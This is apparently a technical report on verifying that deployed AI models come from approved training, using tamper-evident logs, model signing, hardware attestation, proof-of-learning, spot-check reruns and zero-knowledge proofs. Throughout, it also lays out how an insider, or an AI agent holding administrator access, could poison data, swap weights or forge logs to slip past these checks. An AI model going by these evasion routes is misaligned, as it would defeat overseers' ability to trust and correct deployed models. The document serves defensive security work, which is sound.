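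An inclusion proof refers to one root, and an insider who controls the log could change an old entry, rebuild the whole tree and sign a new root. A consistency proof lets an auditor who saved an earlier root detect this. For example, if a log with four entries has root R₄ and four more entries arrive, the new root, R₈, is the hash of R₄ joined to the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. An auditor who saved R₄ needs only that combined hash to recompute R₈. If someone has altered entry 2 and rebuilt the tree, the result will not match the new root. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but a few dozen are enough even for a billion entries.

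This protection fails if the insider can also replace the auditor's saved copy of R₄. It also fails if the insider keeps two logs and shows a clean one to the auditors and another to the people who deploy models. Outside witnesses can deal with both problems. Each witness saves the latest root and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof. The deployment system accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. A witness receives a few hashes and none of the training data, so even a secretive company could ask a university or a competitor to do the job. However, the witness can't tell whether the entries are true.

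### Signatures on models and on the steps that produce them

A log entry is more useful if investigators know who made it. Ordinary digital signatures require somebody to guard a private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived keys, and Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it for models. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and the software creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that identity. Once the signer has signed the model's hash and the signature is in a public append-only log, nobody needs the private key again.

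In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a stable version of this software. It handles models of any size and format, and a company can use its own keys instead of Sigstore's (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Since March 2025 Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Other publishers may be slower to adopt signing. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, has long offered another way to sign uploads, but fewer than 2 per cent of its models use it.

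Almost all the time needed to sign a model goes into hashing its files. Meiklejohn and colleagues took about 32 minutes on a large server to hash and sign the 2.3 terabytes of files in Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time. A version with 8 billion parameters took a second and a half. Even the longer time is trivial compared with training, but half an hour is long enough that engineers in a hurry might want to skip signing.

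Google, which helped to develop the software, recommends checking a model's signature when the model enters a repository, when someone selects it for deployment, and when it becomes the parent checkpoint for more training. Google adds that the guarantee depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. An insider may be the person who runs that infrastructure.

Two standards from ordinary software extend signing from the finished file to the process that produced it. The in-toto standard defines a format for signed statements about one step of production, such as which inputs a build used and which file it produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for such statements. The lowest build level requires the statement to exist. The next requires the build service to sign it, so developers no longer vouch for their own work. The strictest also requires the service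 to keep its signing key inaccessible to the jobs it runs.

Meiklejohn and colleagues apply SLSA's map of possible attacks to models by treating training code as source code, training data as a software dependency and the training run as the build. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses in-toto statements for its lineage records and ties each one to the hash of the model it describes, so an insider can't attach a clean model's record to a poisoned model.

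These rules would help with a swap that happens before approval, which later hash comparisons can't catch. Suppose the training service signs the hash of each checkpoint as it saves it, and approvers reject any file without that signature. They would then reject a model that the insider trained elsewhere. The insider would have to produce the poisoned model inside the official service, where the record should list its data, or compromise the service itself.

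People can still sign things they shouldn't. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want several people to authorise every deployment, and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. They also want a log of who approved the model, what tests it went through and how the company intended it to behave.

### From the approved checkpoint to the served weights

Engineers often convert the approved checkpoint before serving it. They may quantize the weights (round them to save memory) or merge several fine-tuned versions of a model by averaging their weights. Either step gives the served file a different hash, so an insider who swapped the model during the conversion could blame the mismatch on it.

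A company can trace the model it serves back to approved checkpoints by giving every conversion its own lineage record. Suppose engineers merge checkpoints A and B into C, then quantize C to produce D, which the servers load. A checker looks up the record with D as its output and finds that the input was C. The record for C lists A and B as its inputs, and both have approvals. If any record is missing, the company doesn't serve D.

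An insider could still write a false record that names C as the input but convert a poisoned file instead. A second machine can check for this by starting from A and B, repeating the merge and the rounding, and comparing its result with D. This takes far less computing than training. The record must cover everything that affects the result, including the small sample of text that some quantization methods use to decide how to round. The company should also run its safety tests on D, because A and B are different models.

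Comparing one file may not be enough. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that repositories also hold adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a server applies on top of a base model. An insider who loaded a poisoned adapter would change the model's behaviour while the base model's hash stayed correct. The approved list therefore has to cover every file the server loads, including the system prompt, which xAI says someone changed in Grok's case. Repositories also hold "student" models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Developers can't produce a student from the larger model by a quick conversion, so the student needs its own full training record.

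A correct hash doesn't rule out a later swap of the weights, and an insider who controls a server can program it to report the expected hash whatever it is running. Banerjee and Aarne would prefer to run their periodic hash checks through a hardware-enforced channel. Anthropic's prototype instead checks that outputs come from the right weights, which should also expose a swap made after loading. While building it, the company began signing all text that passes between its internal systems. This has caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign.

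With those precautions, records give good support to the identity claim, that the served weights are the approved ones.

### What the GPUs consumed

The derivation claim is harder to prove because a log shows only what someone recorded, and the graphics processors (GPUs) may have used something else. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a company's commitment to a dataset doesn't prove that the company trained on it.

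The insider from the earlier example changes the data loader so that it also reads forty poisoned examples from an unlisted folder. The approved dataset still has the right root, so the check before training succeeds. Every logged example has a valid inclusion proof, but the forty poisoned ones have no log entry, and nothing in the log shows that they are missing. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that tamper-evident logs protect entries from later changes but don't determine which events are logged, and that existing systems often leave out what happened to individual examples.

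Access controls can make it harder to train on data that the lineage record omits. If the training machines can read only from the write-once archive, an insider cannot feed them data from an unlisted folder. A separate team could run the archive, keep its own log of what the machines read, and compare that log with the lineage record. Counting examples is less helpful, because an insider can replace some without changing the total. A run of 10,000 steps with 64 examples per step uses 640,000 examples, even if an insider replaces forty of them.

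Each of these measures adds another system that an insider would have to corrupt, though an administrator who controls all of them could still make the records agree. To show that nothing unrecorded went into a run, a company needs an exact rerun or hardware attestation of what was processed. Still, altering the training program and several independent logs is much harder than copying a file. That seems reason enough to keep the records, even for a company that can't yet repeat its runs.

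Tamper-evident records help investigators once someone has found a problem. With hashes of every parent checkpoint, a company can list all the models that descend from a poisoned one, and with signed approvals it can find out who approved the poisoned data. The records can't establish harmlessness, because a log stores the hash of a poisoned example in the same way as any other.

Tamper-evident records also give reviewers a fixed dataset to inspect, although inspecting all of it is expensive. Anthropic tried checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the principles it trains its models to follow. The check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, and Anthropic no longer runs it routinely. It wasn't looking for data poisoned by an insider, and sampling is a poor way to find such data. If forty poisoned examples lie among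 a million, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them, and the reviewer would still have to recognise a sampled example as poisoned.

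## The case for having hardware vouch for the run

A company that can't repeat its training exactly, or can't afford to, might still get evidence of what went into a run from the processors that carried it out. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected region that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. The processor can also attest to the program by signing a statement that identifies it by its hash. If the program is the approved training code, and it hashes the data it loads and the weights it produces, the signed statement can link the code, the data and the weights.

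Having hardware vouch for the run would fill the main gap in an ordinary log, which contains only what someone recorded. Suppose an insider wants a run to read forty poisoned examples. Changing the data loader would give the code the wrong hash, and adding the examples to the approved dataset would do the same to the data. Using an administrator's password to write them into memory during the run shouldn't work either, because the hardware blocks administrators from that memory.

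Attestation also avoids much of what makes reruns difficult. Nobody repeats the run, so the order in which GPUs add numbers doesn't matter, and nobody has to regenerate reinforcement learning rollouts. The checker sees only hashes, so the data can stay secret. Secrecy matters even more in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. A dishonest participant can then depart from the agreed procedure unnoticed. In *VerifiableFL*, Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) aim to make claims about the data and training algorithm checkable in that setting.

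In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) argue that an outsider can't check a developer's account of its training by retraining the model, because training isn't deterministic and costs too much. They want a trusted system to certify each step as it happens. OPEN-1B has since shown that a long training run can be deterministic, but their point about cost still holds.

### From start-up to signature

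The details differ between manufacturers, but a protected training run would go roughly like this:

1. **Measured start-up.** As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The hardware keeps these hashes, called measurements, in special registers.
2. **Loading by hash.** The training program loads the data, settings and parent checkpoint, and adds their hashes to a register.
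3. **Training.** The program trains the model with no connection through which other data could enter.
4. **Recording the output.** The program hashes the finished weights and adds that hash too.
5. **Signing.** A checker sends a random number. The processor signs this number and the register values with a private key that never leaves the hardware. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one.
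6. **Checking.** The checker uses the manufacturer's public key to confirm that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor, then compares the register values with the approved hashes.

Software can change a register only by having the hardware hash the current value together with a new hash and store the result. If a register starts at 0 and the machine loads firmware with hash *f* and then an operating system with hash *s*, the register holds H(H(0, *f*), *s*), where H is the hash function. A tampered operating system would have a different hash, *s*′. By the time it is running, the register's value already depends on *s*′, and nobody knows a practical way to bring it back to the expected value.

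Post-training has several phases, and long runs crash and restart, so one statement won't cover everything. The statements have to form a chain in which each phase's output hash is the next phase's parent hash. Restarts need the same link, because an insider could alter a checkpoint while it sits in ordinary storage.

In reinforcement learning, the grader may run on a different machine from the training program. The training program's statement then covers only the scores it received, and an insider could have rigged the grader that produced them. The grader therefore needs its own protected environment, and the two programs must check each other's statements before exchanging data. Attestation also doesn't stop an insider from choosing among seeds, since every trial run would have a valid statement. The approved program could draw the seed itself, but the company would still need a record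 of every discarded run.

Attestation can cover serving as well. The server hashes the weights while loading them, and the processor signs the result. This is one way to build the hardware-enforced channel that Banerjee and Aarne want for checking served models. If the measured inputs include the system prompt, the check also covers changes like the one xAI reported in Grok's prompt.

### What the verifiable-training project built

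Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, and Millet works at Mithril Security, a French start-up. In July 2024 their organisations presented AICert, an open-source tool that fine-tunes a model and returns a signed certificate linking the weights to the code and data.

AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* and *AICert* (2023) describe what goes into each of the TPM's registers.

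| Register | What AICert records there | How the user checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Firmware | Automatically, against known values |
| 4 | Core of the operating system | Automatically, against known values |
| 12 and 13 | Extra start-up options and system extensions | Automatically; both must be zero |
| 14 | Base model, dataset and other inputs | By hand |
| 8 | Trained weights | By hand |
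| 15 | Certificate that identifies the server | By hand |

The manual checks matter most for catching insider tampering. If nobody compares register 14 with the list of approved data, a poisoned dataset can go unnoticed even though the certificate is valid and correctly identifies it. A company using such a tool would want its deployment system to make the comparison and reject any model that fails.

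AICert keeps out unlisted data in a sensible way. The user must name exact versions of the model and dataset, and the tool downloads them before training. Fine-tuning then runs in a software container with no outside connection, so it can't fetch anything else.

The demonstration was small. The example configuration fine-tunes TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on a file of about 2,000 examples, and the default machine has one A100 GPU. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* lists support for multiple GPUs as "coming soon" and tells users not to run the tool in production. Aguirre and Millet add that no third party has audited the tool and that it handles only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data. The demonstration therefore didn't test whether a company can keep its training data secret, which is one of the main attractions of attestation.

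AICert also identifies some inputs by SHA-1, an older hash function. Since 2017 researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An insider who prepared a clean file and a poisoned file with the same hash might be able to get the clean one approved and train on the poisoned one. Switching to SHA-256 would fix this.

A more serious limitation is that a TPM isn't a trusted execution environment. It records which software started, but doesn't stop an administrator of the underlying machine from changing memory afterwards. AICert also uses a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider supplies in software. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* therefore treats the provider as trusted. That is reasonable for a developer who rents machines from Microsoft, but a company that runs its own data centre would be trusting its own administrators, any of whom could be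 the insider. Aguirre and Millet planned to move to Azure's confidential GPUs, which would address this weakness.

### What protection costs when many GPUs share a run

Confidential computing means running programs in trusted execution environments. On current Nvidia systems, the main processor protects a virtual machine, the GPU protects its own memory, and each produces its own signed report.

Training on several GPUs is harder to protect because they have to combine their gradients (adjustments to the weights) at every step. Someone who could tap or alter that traffic could change the model, so the GPUs encrypt each message and attach a code that reveals any alteration. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a common method in which GPUs pass gradients around a ring. With *n* GPUs and *k* rounds of exchange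 per training step, they counted 4*k*(*n* − 1) of these security operations. GPT-2 XL needed 142 rounds, so four GPUs had to perform 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step.

Nvidia hadn't released drivers for protected training on several GPUs at once, so researchers wrote their own encryption software to imitate it. With this software, training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2 XL slowdown to about three times.

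Newer hardware does far better. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, which have built-in encryption for the links between them. They ran each test both with and without protection.

| Model and number format | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
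| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word.) All of the extra time came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. By comparison, deterministic software made OPEN-1B about five times slower, not counting the time needed to rerun any steps. The two tests used different models and machines, but the gap is large enough to suggest that attestation adds much less delay.

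Estimates of how much protection slows serving depend on the software. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of 1 to 3 per cent with a well-configured system, but 35 to 39 per cent with one standard setup on a single GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports losses of 13 to 27 per cent on the newer B300 before any changes were made. Most of that loss came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, and changing one scheduling option recovered 57 per cent of it in one test. An engineer who measured only the default setup might wrongly conclude that protection slows serving too much.

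Both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and neither tested whether the protection could withstand an attack. Yin and Wang's main B300 results come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the protected machine.

A frontier training run needs many more than eight GPUs. In ordinary clusters, network cards can read and write GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this. Data travelling between GPUs in different machines has to pass through the main processors of both. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted channel between a GPU and its main processor carried about 10 gigabytes a second, whereas Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes a second between two protected GPUs inside one machine. Neither team measured training across several machines, so the 10 to 13 per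 cent figure may not hold for a large cluster. Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard for connecting protected devices to remove the detour through the main processors eventually.

Nvidia's next generation of GPUs extends the protected area from eight GPUs to 72. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection within a rack. Nvidia says the system is in full production and that one planned facility in Japan will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, or about 380 racks. A training run that used all of them would also need protected connections between racks.

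Yin and Wang found another gap, in the switches that connect GPUs within a B300 machine. Software on the host controls how those switches route traffic, and the attestation covers neither that software nor the routes it sets. The company still has to trust the host's administrators for this part of the system.

### Stolen keys, faulty code and physical access

An insider who extracts a processor's private key can sign a statement about a training run that never happened, and the manufacturer's certificate will confirm that the key is genuine. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

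A company can reduce this risk by accepting statements only from processors in its own inventory, so that a key extracted from a server elsewhere would be useless. It can also require matching statements from the main processor and the GPU, which often come from different manufacturers. But a large cluster still gives an insider thousands of processors to try, and compromising one may be enough to tamper with a run, because every GPU contributes to the shared weights. Occasionally rerunning part of the training would provide a check that doesn't depend on the keys.

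Attestation does not catch mistakes in approved code, because the hardware certifies flawed code the same way it certifies sound code. For example, AICert's firewall rules block most traffic from the host machine but allow DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses and hackers have long used to smuggle data. An insider who loosened the rules would change register 4, and the check would fail. But if the existing DNS exception turned out to be exploitable, every certificate would still look correct. Mithril Security says users have to inspect AICert itself as well as the training code and data.

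The best approach is to keep the measured software small and change it rarely, so that reviewers can read it properly. They also need to build it from source and confirm that the result matches the approved hash, because otherwise the machine may be running a different program from the one they reviewed. This is realistic for a data loader or a stripped-down operating system, but harder for a full post-training system that engineers modify every day. A flaw in a shared compiler or library could also survive the review.

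Physical access may be the most awkward problem, because confidential computing was developed for cloud customers who distrust the provider's software and administrators. A developer worried about insiders may own the building, employ the technicians and control access to the server room. In 2025, several groups of academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat confidential computing protections by attaching inexpensive equipment to its memory. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to withstand such attacks.

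Locks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone would help. Training in another company's data centre would give stronger protection, because the developer's staff could submit jobs but not touch the machines, and the data centre's staff, who could touch them, could not approve code or data. An attack that needed both physical access and approval of code or data would require people at two companies to conspire. Executives are harder to constrain because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. An executive might order staff to accept a model without a valid statement.

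Attestation looks stronger when the insider is an AI agent rather than a person. An agent with an administrator's password could edit logs or replace files in seconds, but it would need a person's help to attach a probe to a memory chip. Trusted execution environments are built mainly to stop software attacks, and an agent would usually attack that way.

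## The case for checking samples or mathematical proofs instead of the whole run

Repeating a whole training run roughly doubles its computing bill. A company could instead divide the run into 1,000 segments, save a checkpoint at the end of each, and repeat only 20 segments chosen at random, which would take 2 per cent of the original computing. An insider who can't predict the choice risks getting caught with every segment they alter, even though most segments are never checked.

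Each repeated segment starts from a saved checkpoint, so rounding differences have only a few steps to grow. The checkers can also work on many segments at once, and they don't have to trust a signing key inside a processor.

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof, a type of mathematical proof, to convince a checker that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. A university or a government could then check a training run without seeing any of the data.

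Researchers designed most of these methods to settle who owns a model or to police agreements between governments. They had large-scale cheating in mind, such as claiming a whole model that somebody else trained, but an insider may need to change very little.

### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a procedure to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it, and to help a developer who spreads training over other people's computers check that those computers did the work. The trainer keeps a log, and a verifier repeats parts of the logged training.

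1. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps. The log also records the settings, which examples went into each step, and hashes of those examples.
2. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it or has it time-stamped.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If they are supposed to be random, a statistical test shows whether they look it. If they come from an earlier model, that model needs its own log.
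4. For each pass through the data, the verifier ranks the logged changes in the weights by size and recomputes the *Q* largest, each of which covers *k* steps.
5. The verifier accepts the log if every recomputed checkpoint lies within a distance δ of the logged one.

Suppose a run makes five passes over its data, each of 1,000 steps, and saves the weights every ten steps. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, the 500 checkpoints take up about 8 terabytes. A verifier who recomputes the two ten-step intervals in each pass where the weights changed most repeats 100 of the 5,000 steps, or 2 per cent. The trainer can keep the data private until the verifier asks for particular examples, which here would be about a tenth of the data.

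The verifier picks the largest changes because honest training usually moves the weights in small steps, while a forger who stitches together unrelated checkpoints leaves a jump. The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences, and Jia and colleagues suggest setting it to the average of a few training updates. That is loose for catching insider tampering, since an insider might be able to add one extra step of ordinary size without exceeding it.

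Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training the model. They assumed the forger was a thief who had the final weights and the dataset but didn't know the random choices made during training. An insider on the training team knows those choices, has the real log, and doesn't need to save computing. The insider could train the model in full, add poisoned examples along the way, and then edit a few lines of the log.

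### Why a close match doesn't identify the data

A training step moves each weight by the average effect of the examples in a batch, and different batches can have the same average. If one example would move a weight by +3 and another by −1, a batch of the two moves it by +1, and so does a batch of two examples that would move it by +2 and 0. A dishonest trainer could use the first batch and log the second.

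*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Thudi, Jia and colleagues, builds on proof-of-learning logs to show that "unlearning", the removal of an example's influence from a trained model, isn't always well defined. If a log without the example can lead to nearly the same weights as a log with it, the weights aren't enough to determine whether the trainer used the example.

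Matching the exact value of every weight is far harder than matching one. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that an image in a common test set consists of 3,072 whole numbers, while an update to even a small image classifier has 270,000 components. An attacker who doctors the image can therefore produce only a tiny share of the possible updates. The tolerance makes this easier, because the attacker only has to come close.

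Fang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original proposal, found two weaknesses in it. One is the fixed tolerance, δ. The amount of noise depends on the hardware and software and varies during training, so a δ large enough to accept every honest step is too loose for some of them. An attacker can choose data or settings so that the recomputed update points in a different direction from the logged one but is still within δ of it.

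An earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues had used this weakness, but with checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance that let the model differ by 10 per cent. It stopped working when Fang and colleagues cut both the interval and the tolerance to a tenth. Their own attacks worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. Fang and colleagues also found a partial remedy: scaling the tolerance to the size of each update, which limits how far the update's direction can be off. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would stop future attacks.

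The other weakness is how the verifier chooses which steps to check. If the verifier always recomputes the largest changes, an attacker can make those honestly and put the false ones among the smaller changes. Fang and colleagues know of no way to pick a small set of steps whose correctness would guarantee that the rest are correct. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists a proof-of-learning that withstands attack as an unsolved problem.

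A company that trains deterministically, as Gensyn did with OPEN-1B, can avoid much of this because an exact comparison needs no tolerance. Choosing segments at random after the run's hashes are final stops the insider from planning around the check. The remaining weakness is that most segments go unchecked.

### Testing what a model has memorized

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment. The adversary they consider is closer to an insider than Jia's thief. It trained the model itself, wants to lie about the data, and will spend more than the original training cost if necessary.

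Their main test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just been trained on. They measure this by subtracting the model's error on that text from its average error on held-out text. In their experiments, the score for a segment's data peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded. If a trainer has made up a checkpoint, for instance by averaging two real ones, the peak is missing.

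A related test estimates how much of the listed data the trainer left out. The verifier measures how much each text's score rose during the segment and finds the threshold that a tenth of the held-out texts fall below. Very few of the texts the model trained on should fall below it. If 5 per cent of the listed texts do, half the rate for held-out texts, up to half of the list may have been left out of training.

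Data the trainer added but didn't list is harder to find, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues instead measure how far the weights moved during each segment of training. A segment with a lot of extra data moves the weights further than neighbouring segments do, and the verifier can then retrain that segment.

They also want to stop a trainer from constructing a second dataset that leads to the same weights, as in the forgeries above, so they derive the random seed for the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of one example then gives a completely different order. The trainer still chooses a 32-bit number to add to the seed, which allows several experiments on the same data. As with any seed, someone outside the training team should draw this number instead.

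The researchers trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. Testing 1 per cent of the data in each segment was usually enough, and they estimated that the new tests took 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. Retraining suspicious segments takes additional computation.

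| What the trainer hides | What gives it away | Result with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier data | Visible |
| Checkpoints made by averaging others | No peak in memorization | Visible with 1% of the data |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data left out | Too many listed texts with low scores | The estimate separated all three from honest training |
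| 50% more data of the same kind in one segment | The weights moved too far | Visible, but not in the memorization test |
| 5% more data of a different kind in one segment | The weights moved too far | Visible, but not in the memorization test |

The last row is the most relevant to insider tampering, and 5 per cent is a lot of data. Each segment covered about 490 million tokens, so the addition was roughly 25 million tokens of computer code. Forty poisoned examples of 1,000 tokens each would total 40,000 tokens, about 600 times fewer.

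Choi and colleagues write that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. Their method doesn't deal with small additions of data and can't detect backdoors, whether these come from extra data or from small direct changes to the weights. A trainer might also hide a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The defence against a second dataset doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because it needs a dataset that is complete before training starts.

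### Snapshots from the chips

All these checks begin with checkpoints that the developer hands over. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes getting some of the evidence from the chips instead. At random moments, software built into a chip would pause the chip, copy the part of the model in its memory, and record a hash of the copy. The developer would keep the data, settings and checkpoints of every run. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes, and ask the developer for a training history that leads to each one.

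The snapshots have to be taken at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. The inspectors also check the chip for signs of tampering.

Shavit wants governments to be able to check that nobody has secretly trained a very large model. He assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, and aims for a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. Larger runs take fewer inspections to catch. If an owner has 1,000 chips, inspectors would need about 243 inspections a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, but only 29 for one the size of PaLM, a Google model that took about eight times as much computing. Detecting a still larger run anywhere in a world with 10 million such chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency has.

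Shavit says the system doesn't apply to small-scale training, and acknowledges that fine-tuning a large model can also do serious harm. Suppose an insider at a company with 100,000 chips fine-tunes a poisoned copy of a model on eight of them for one day. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one of the eight records one during the run. If inspectors check 1 per cent of the company's chips, their chance of finding a snapshot from that run is below 1 per cent.

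A company could do much better on its own premises, since it can collect the hashes from every chip and take snapshots more often. If each chip takes one snapshot a day on average, the chance that at least one of the eight chips records something rises above 99.9 per cent. A snapshot that matches no approved run would be a warning that someone may be preparing a model swap. This check depends on special chip software that the insider can't alter, and it wouldn't help if the insider trained the copy somewhere else.

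If the insider instead adds forty examples to an approved run, the snapshots look normal for that run. Someone would have to repeat the training up to a snapshot to find that it contradicts the record. Snapshots can therefore provide reference hashes that the training team can't edit, which a rerun can be checked against, but they don't replace the rerun.

### The odds of catching a small change

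Suppose the comparison is exact, the checkpoints are fixed in advance, and the checkers choose 20 of 1,000 segments at random. If the insider has altered one segment, the checkers have a 2 per cent chance of choosing it.

A spot check can catch an alteration only in the segment it reruns, because it starts from the checkpoint saved at the beginning of that segment, which already includes the effect of any earlier alteration. If the insider changed segment 400, the weights in every later segment would be affected, but a check of segment 401 would start from the altered weights, apply the recorded data and get a perfect match. Only a check of segment 400 would fail. A rerun from the beginning would differ from segment 400 onwards.

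If the insider has altered 100 segments, the first check has a 900/1,000 chance of missing them all, the second 899/999, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives about 0.12, so the checkers have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one altered segment.

| Altered segments out of 1,000 | 20 checked | 100 checked | 500 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 99.9% |
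| 100 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The top row shows that when only one segment has been altered, the chance of detecting it equals the share of the run that the company repeats. To be 90 per cent sure of finding it, the company has to repeat 90 per cent of the training, which saves little work compared with repeating all of it.

A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps with 64 examples per step can be divided into 1,000 segments of ten steps. Forty poisoned examples fit into a single step. If the insider puts them all there, the checkers catch them 2 per cent of the time. If the examples are scattered at random through the run, they affect about 39 segments, and the chance of catching them rises to about 55 per cent. An insider who controls the data loader can put them all in one step.

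This arrangement may weaken the attack, since models tend to forget. Choi and colleagues saw memorization of data fade after the segment in which the model trained on it. An insider might therefore have to repeat the examples, which would expose more segments, or put them near the end of the run. The company could respond by always checking the last few segments along with its random sample. That would also catch an insider who replaced the final checkpoint with a different file, because the recorded training wouldn't produce that file. The company should also check any segment that crashed and restarted, because a restart is a convenient time to alter a saved checkpoint.

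Gensyn's developers wanted more than probabilistic assurance against backdoors, and the arithmetic supports them. Spot checks are an efficient way to catch someone who makes changes throughout a run. A 2 per cent risk of discovery might deter an employee with a career to lose, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

### Proving the training in zero knowledge

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every step of a training run. The prover's software turns the computation into a very long list of equations and produces a short proof that all of them hold. Someone with the proof can check it quickly without seeing the numbers in the equations. In a proof of training, those numbers would include the data and the weights, and the equations would tie them to hashes the developer published beforehand.

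The difficulty is the computation needed to make the proof. In 2023 Garg and colleagues experimented with proofs of training for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested a neural network with 10 million parameters, and each training step reportedly took about 22 minutes to prove. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take about five months to prove, for a model thousands of times smaller than those that companies deploy.

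Fine-tuning can take less computation to prove if it changes only a small set of added weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that VeriLoRA needs about 250 seconds per step to prove this kind of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one A100 processor, which a company could afford. But VeriLoRA, like other existing systems, proves a whole-number version of the calculation. Processors train with floating-point numbers and round as they go, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the weights.

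In their own paper, from June 2026, they argue that a working prototype for the biggest training runs could be ready in about 36 months and would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of training. Baker and colleagues had earlier estimated that proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

The design works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
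2. During training, the processors hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. Separate devices hash the traffic between machines, so that the developer isn't the only source of evidence.
3. Once the record is final, an auditor reveals a random number that they had committed to before training. It determines which steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
4. The developer repeats the chosen steps and proves in zero knowledge that the selected numbers match the hashes and follow from one another by the declared arithmetic.

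The equations describe the processors' actual rounding, which is an advance on earlier systems if it works, but much of the saving comes from sampling. Even within one large matrix, the proof checks only 4,605 entries. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰, but the check will probably miss errors confined to a handful of entries.

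The auditor also samples the steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 100,000 steps and a budget of $100 million. Proving one full step takes about seven hours on 1,024 processors and costs about $14,000. They propose ten of these proofs and 10,600 cheaper ones that each cover part of a step, at a total cost of about $326,000, or a third of 1 per cent of the budget. Most of the overall cost increase of 2 to 10 per cent comes from making the training deterministic.

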